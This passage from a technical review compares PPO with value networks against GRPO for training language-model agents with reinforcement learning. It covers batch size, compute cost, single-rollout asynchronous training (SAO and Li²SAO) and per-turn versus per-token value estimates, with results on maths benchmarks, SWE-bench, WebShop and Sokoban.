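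Some of PPO's lead may come from training on a wider variety of tasks. Each update used 128 responses, which covered 128 tasks in PPO but 8 in GRPO, because GRPO attempted each task 16 times. Over the whole run, PPO trained on 25,600 tasks, counting repeats, and GRPO on 1,600, so GRPO never saw most of the 14,101 tasks in the training set. In maths and HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues checked how group size affects the direction of GRPO's update and found that groups of 16 were close to the best choice. They used fixed policies, however, so the check can't show what a policy gains over a whole run from seeing more tasks.

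The value network's privileged information probably isn't the main reason for PPO's results in maths. Removing the reference answer and solution changed accuracy on the test benchmarks by at most 0.3 points, although explained variance at the last token fell from 0.97 to 0.53. Much better prediction near the end of a response again made little difference to the policy. For terminal agents, the value network saw the hidden tests and the target state of the computer, and no run left these out. They could matter more than the reference answer and solution do in maths, because a maths problem determines its answer but a terminal agent's input doesn't determine the tests or the target state.

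Bootstrapping mattered less in the control tasks than the literature on credit assignment might suggest. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. A baseline that changed during the episode was enough to keep PPO ahead on the longest HalfCheetah task. But the value network in that task also received the reward accumulated so far, which makes the final score much easier to predict, and a value network for a maths solution has no such running total.

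### Do alignment and noise explain the results?

Wei and colleagues measured both alignment and noise scale in the control tasks. They froze policies at several points in training, estimated each policy's true gradient from about two million episodes, and compared PPO's and GRPO's updates on the same policy. In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO in all 90 comparisons after the first 500 updates, but a lower noise scale in 66 of them. In the other 24, PPO was worse on both measures, so the formula would favour GRPO at every batch size.

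With $c$ and $v$ estimated from large batches, the approximation accurately predicted the cosine for smaller batches, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO's alignment also fell further as training went on.

As episodes grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032) and 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533). The growth was uneven, and in Pendulum most of it came between 5 and 25 actions.

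The HalfCheetah policy has only 5,772 parameters, and every update used fresh episodes. But language-model training often uses responses from slightly older policies, and its optimizer changes the direction of the update as well as its size. The language-model results follow the same pattern, but no one has measured $c$ and $v$ for the terminal agents, so developers can't yet use the formula to calculate the right batch size for such a run.

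### The cost in computation

For terminal agents, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8%, slightly above the 32.9% for GRPO with 512. The PPO run needed an estimated 91 hours on an H100 processor, compared with 342 for GRPO. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of preliminary value-network training that all the PPO runs shared. A developer training only one policy would need about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

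At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18% to 29% less computation. At that batch size, averaging over responses had removed enough noise that the value network no longer improved the result. In maths, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update reached the highest average accuracy of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch.

These estimates assume an efficient system that is never idle. They also leave out the CPUs that run the agents' computers, whose cost grows with the number of attempts. Including that cost would favour smaller batches, with which PPO does well.

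All runs in a setting had the same number of policy updates, and the language-model runs used the same policy learning rate at every batch size. GRPO might reach PPO's accuracy in fewer hours by using small batches for more updates, perhaps with a lower learning rate. Wei and colleagues didn't test this, so the almost fourfold difference between 91 and 342 hours may overstate the saving. They also used only one starting model for each language task, and both models were small.

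### Why long agent tasks favour value networks

An agent's attempt at a task, called a rollout, can take dozens of turns. Generating rollouts accounted for about 80% of GRPO's computation in the terminal experiments. *PEARL* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time for an 8-billion-parameter agent that fixes software bugs, even though rollout generation used four times as many processors as training.

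Using 24 processors for rollouts instead of 16 cut the time to generate a batch by only 10.3%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even if every rollout had its own group of processors, generation would take 216 seconds per batch, compared with 164 for training. A value network adds work for the training processors, which in such a system often wait for new rollouts. They could do some of that work while they wait, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test value networks.

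Rollouts also vary greatly in length, so methods with a group baseline lose more time waiting for the slowest attempt. Some environments allow only one attempt. For example, a user who asks an assistant to rewrite a letter reacts to only one draft, so there is no group to average.

### Training on one rollout at a time

Hou, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University designed Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO) for these conditions (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, July 2026). In SAO, the policy attempts each task once, and the program trains it on each rollout as soon as the rollout is complete.

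A rollout may contain text from several versions of the policy, so SAO compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was generated. In the maths runs, SAO drops a token from the update if the ratio of the current probability to the original one is outside 0.7 to 6. PPO's clipping would still use some of these tokens, such as one with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen sharply.

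SAO gives the value network extensive preliminary training, then updates it twice for every policy update. It keeps the network's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, fixed because training them produced very large gradients. SAO also computes advantages only at tokens that the policy wrote. If an agent runs a search, the advantage estimate goes directly from the last token of the search command to the first token the agent writes after reading the results.

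This removes only the predictions made partway through the search results. It doesn't filter out the randomness of the environment, although Hou and colleagues argue that it does. If the search happens to return the right page, the next prediction will be higher, and the search command will still get credit for the luck.

The SAO experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B with 128 rollouts per update. GRPO used the same number, with 8 rollouts for each of 16 prompts. The first four tests are maths problems that the model could solve using Python, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs.

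| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's token rule | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores come from before the collapse. The rule for dropping tokens fixed this and accounts for most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO. A fair test of the value network compares SAO with GRPO using the same rule, and there SAO leads by 2.8 to 4.3 points. The two methods were about equal for the first 400 updates, and SAO pulled ahead only after that. The batch size of 128 is also in the range where Wei and colleagues found an advantage for PPO on agent tasks, so the result might not hold with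 much larger batches. SAO, like PPO in their experiments, also saw more different prompts per update than GRPO did.

SAO's changes to value-network training seem to matter. A version with only the token rule, presumably without those changes, scored 94.2% on AIME 2025, 0.7 points above GRPO. With one value update per policy update instead of two, SAO scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.8% on BeyondAIME. Training the attention layers as well lowered SAO's AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points to 90.6%, but its BeyondAIME score by only 0.3 points to 74.5%, so the benefit of leaving those layers untrained is uncertain.

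Using the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt as the baseline takes much less compute, but the trained model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the starting model. Such an average may be out of date by the time the policy returns to a prompt.

Hou and colleagues also simulated a user whose taste changes, using another language model to reward good writing first in a cute style, then in the grandiose style of a teenage fantasy hero, and finally in a classical style. SAO adapted to each change faster than a method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, and it earned more reward once it had adapted. GRPO could not be tested because the simulation allowed only one attempt per prompt. The averaging method was easy to beat, however, because its baseline is the same for easy and hard requests.

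### Value networks in released models

Wei and colleagues say that open-source developers have largely abandoned value networks since DeepSeek-R1, citing their memory use, added complexity and unreliable predictions. One exception is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them used for each token. Hou and colleagues state that SAO was part of GLM-5.2's reinforcement learning for agent tasks. Two of them did the work as interns at Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

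This shows that a developer used a value network at large scale in 2026, but not how much the network contributed, because the paper's experiments were all on the 30-billion-parameter model. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not transfer to smaller models or shorter tasks.

### Starting without a trained value network

Neither SAO's value network nor the process that trained it is public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com tried to reproduce SAO without the preliminary training. In *Li2SAO*, they started the value network as a copy of the policy and updated it ten times before training the policy. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on maths problems, once with text alone and once with a Python interpreter, using 128 rollouts per update.

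When the policy started learning, the value network's explained variance was about −3 with text alone and −5 with Python, far worse than always predicting the average return. Explained variance rose above zero within about 40 updates, but the policy took longer to recover. After 100 updates, its average score on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 was 9.9 points below GRPO's with text alone and 6.0 points below with Python.

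While the value network is still inaccurate, Bai and colleagues' own method, Li²SAO, trains the policy with GRPO's advantages, using a group of eight attempts at each problem. During this phase, the value network learns to predict the reward minus the group's average. If 40% of a group's attempts succeed, the target is 0.6 for a success and −0.4 for a failure. Predicting the prompt's difficulty no longer reduces the network's error, so the network has to learn what distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Another loss term penalizes the network unless it predicts a higher value at the end of a successful attempt than at the end of a failed one.

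Training switches permanently to one rollout per prompt once the network's predictions pass two accuracy tests, or after 150 updates at the latest. The switch came after 142 updates with text alone and 137 with Python. The network then has to learn to predict the full reward, including the part its earlier targets left out.

| Accuracy on AIME after 500 updates | GRPO | SAO without preliminary training | Li²SAO |
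|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| With Python | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |

Without preliminary training, the value network lowered performance on single responses and raised it slightly when the model used a tool. Bai and colleagues suggest that a value network helps more when a rollout contains a plan, several tool calls and a later mistake. Wei and colleagues' results on longer tasks agree with this, but a difference of 1.4 points on 90 exam problems is weak evidence. Li²SAO's 3.4-point lead over GRPO with text alone is more substantial. Removing the group-centred targets or the ranking term generally lowered its accuracy, so the value network's training contributed to the gain.

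The runs also show how much time groups can waste. Each used eight A800 processors, divided between training and generating rollouts.

| Method | Processors for training and rollouts | Hours, text alone | Hours, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| SAO without preliminary training | 4 and 4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |
| Li²SAO | 4 and 4 | 28.9 | 33.1 |

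On text alone, Li²SAO took 44% less time than GRPO when both divided the processors the same way, but only 21% less when GRPO used its better division. With Python, the savings were 32% and 16%. GRPO's responses grew longer than the others' on text alone, which may explain part of the saving there. With Python, the reproduction of SAO ended with the longest responses but still finished sooner than GRPO.

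GRPO also trained on the most outdated rollouts. When Li²SAO switched to single rollouts, the average gap between the policy that generated a rollout and the policy being trained dropped sharply. The value network makes single rollouts usable, but it doesn't produce this improvement by itself.

### One value per token or one per turn?

On agent tasks, the value network could predict once per turn instead of at every token. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's whole reply in a turn as a single action. The network predicts the value just before each reply, and every token in the reply gets the same advantage.

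When each action is a whole turn, a λ below 1 no longer makes the final reward vanish. Li and colleagues found that λ = 0.9 worked well with a discount factor of 0.99. In a ten-turn task, these settings give the final reward a weight of about 35% in the first turn's advantage. When each action was a single token, values of λ below 1 made training diverge, so they kept λ at 1.

The tests used WebShop, in which an agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The table gives average rewards.

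| Task and policy | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO trained successfully, token-level PPO was no better, and turn-level PPO was ahead by only 0.02 or 0.03. The methods differed more in stability. Only GRPO collapsed on Sokoban, and the variety of puzzles can't explain this because all the methods used 16 attempts per puzzle.

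For WebShop with reasoning, Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from collapsing by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more questions with fewer attempts each. Only the last change delayed the collapse, and none prevented it. They conclude that GRPO's noisy, uniform advantages are the cause. In SAO's experiments, however, GRPO became stable as soon as the update dropped tokens whose probabilities had changed too much, which suggests another possible cause. Li and colleagues didn't test such a rule. A value network doesn't guarantee stability either. VAPO, which uses one, collapsed after about 90 updates in SAO's tests when it ran without the rule.

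By contrast, Hou and colleagues got better results with a value for every token than with one value per turn. After 400 updates, SAO with per-token values scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. The better of two per-turn versions scored 87.3% and 62.8%.

The two studies used different settings for their token-level methods. SAO adjusted λ to the length of the rollout, so its token-level version could bootstrap without losing the final reward. Li and colleagues tuned λ for their turn-level method but fixed it at 1 for the token-level one, which may explain part of the turn-level gain. The tasks also differed. A turn in WebShop is a short thought and one click, so a single advantage for the whole turn loses little detail. In SAO's maths problems, one turn can contain a long chain of reasoning with both the decisive idea and a mistake, and a single advantage can't distinguish between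 them.
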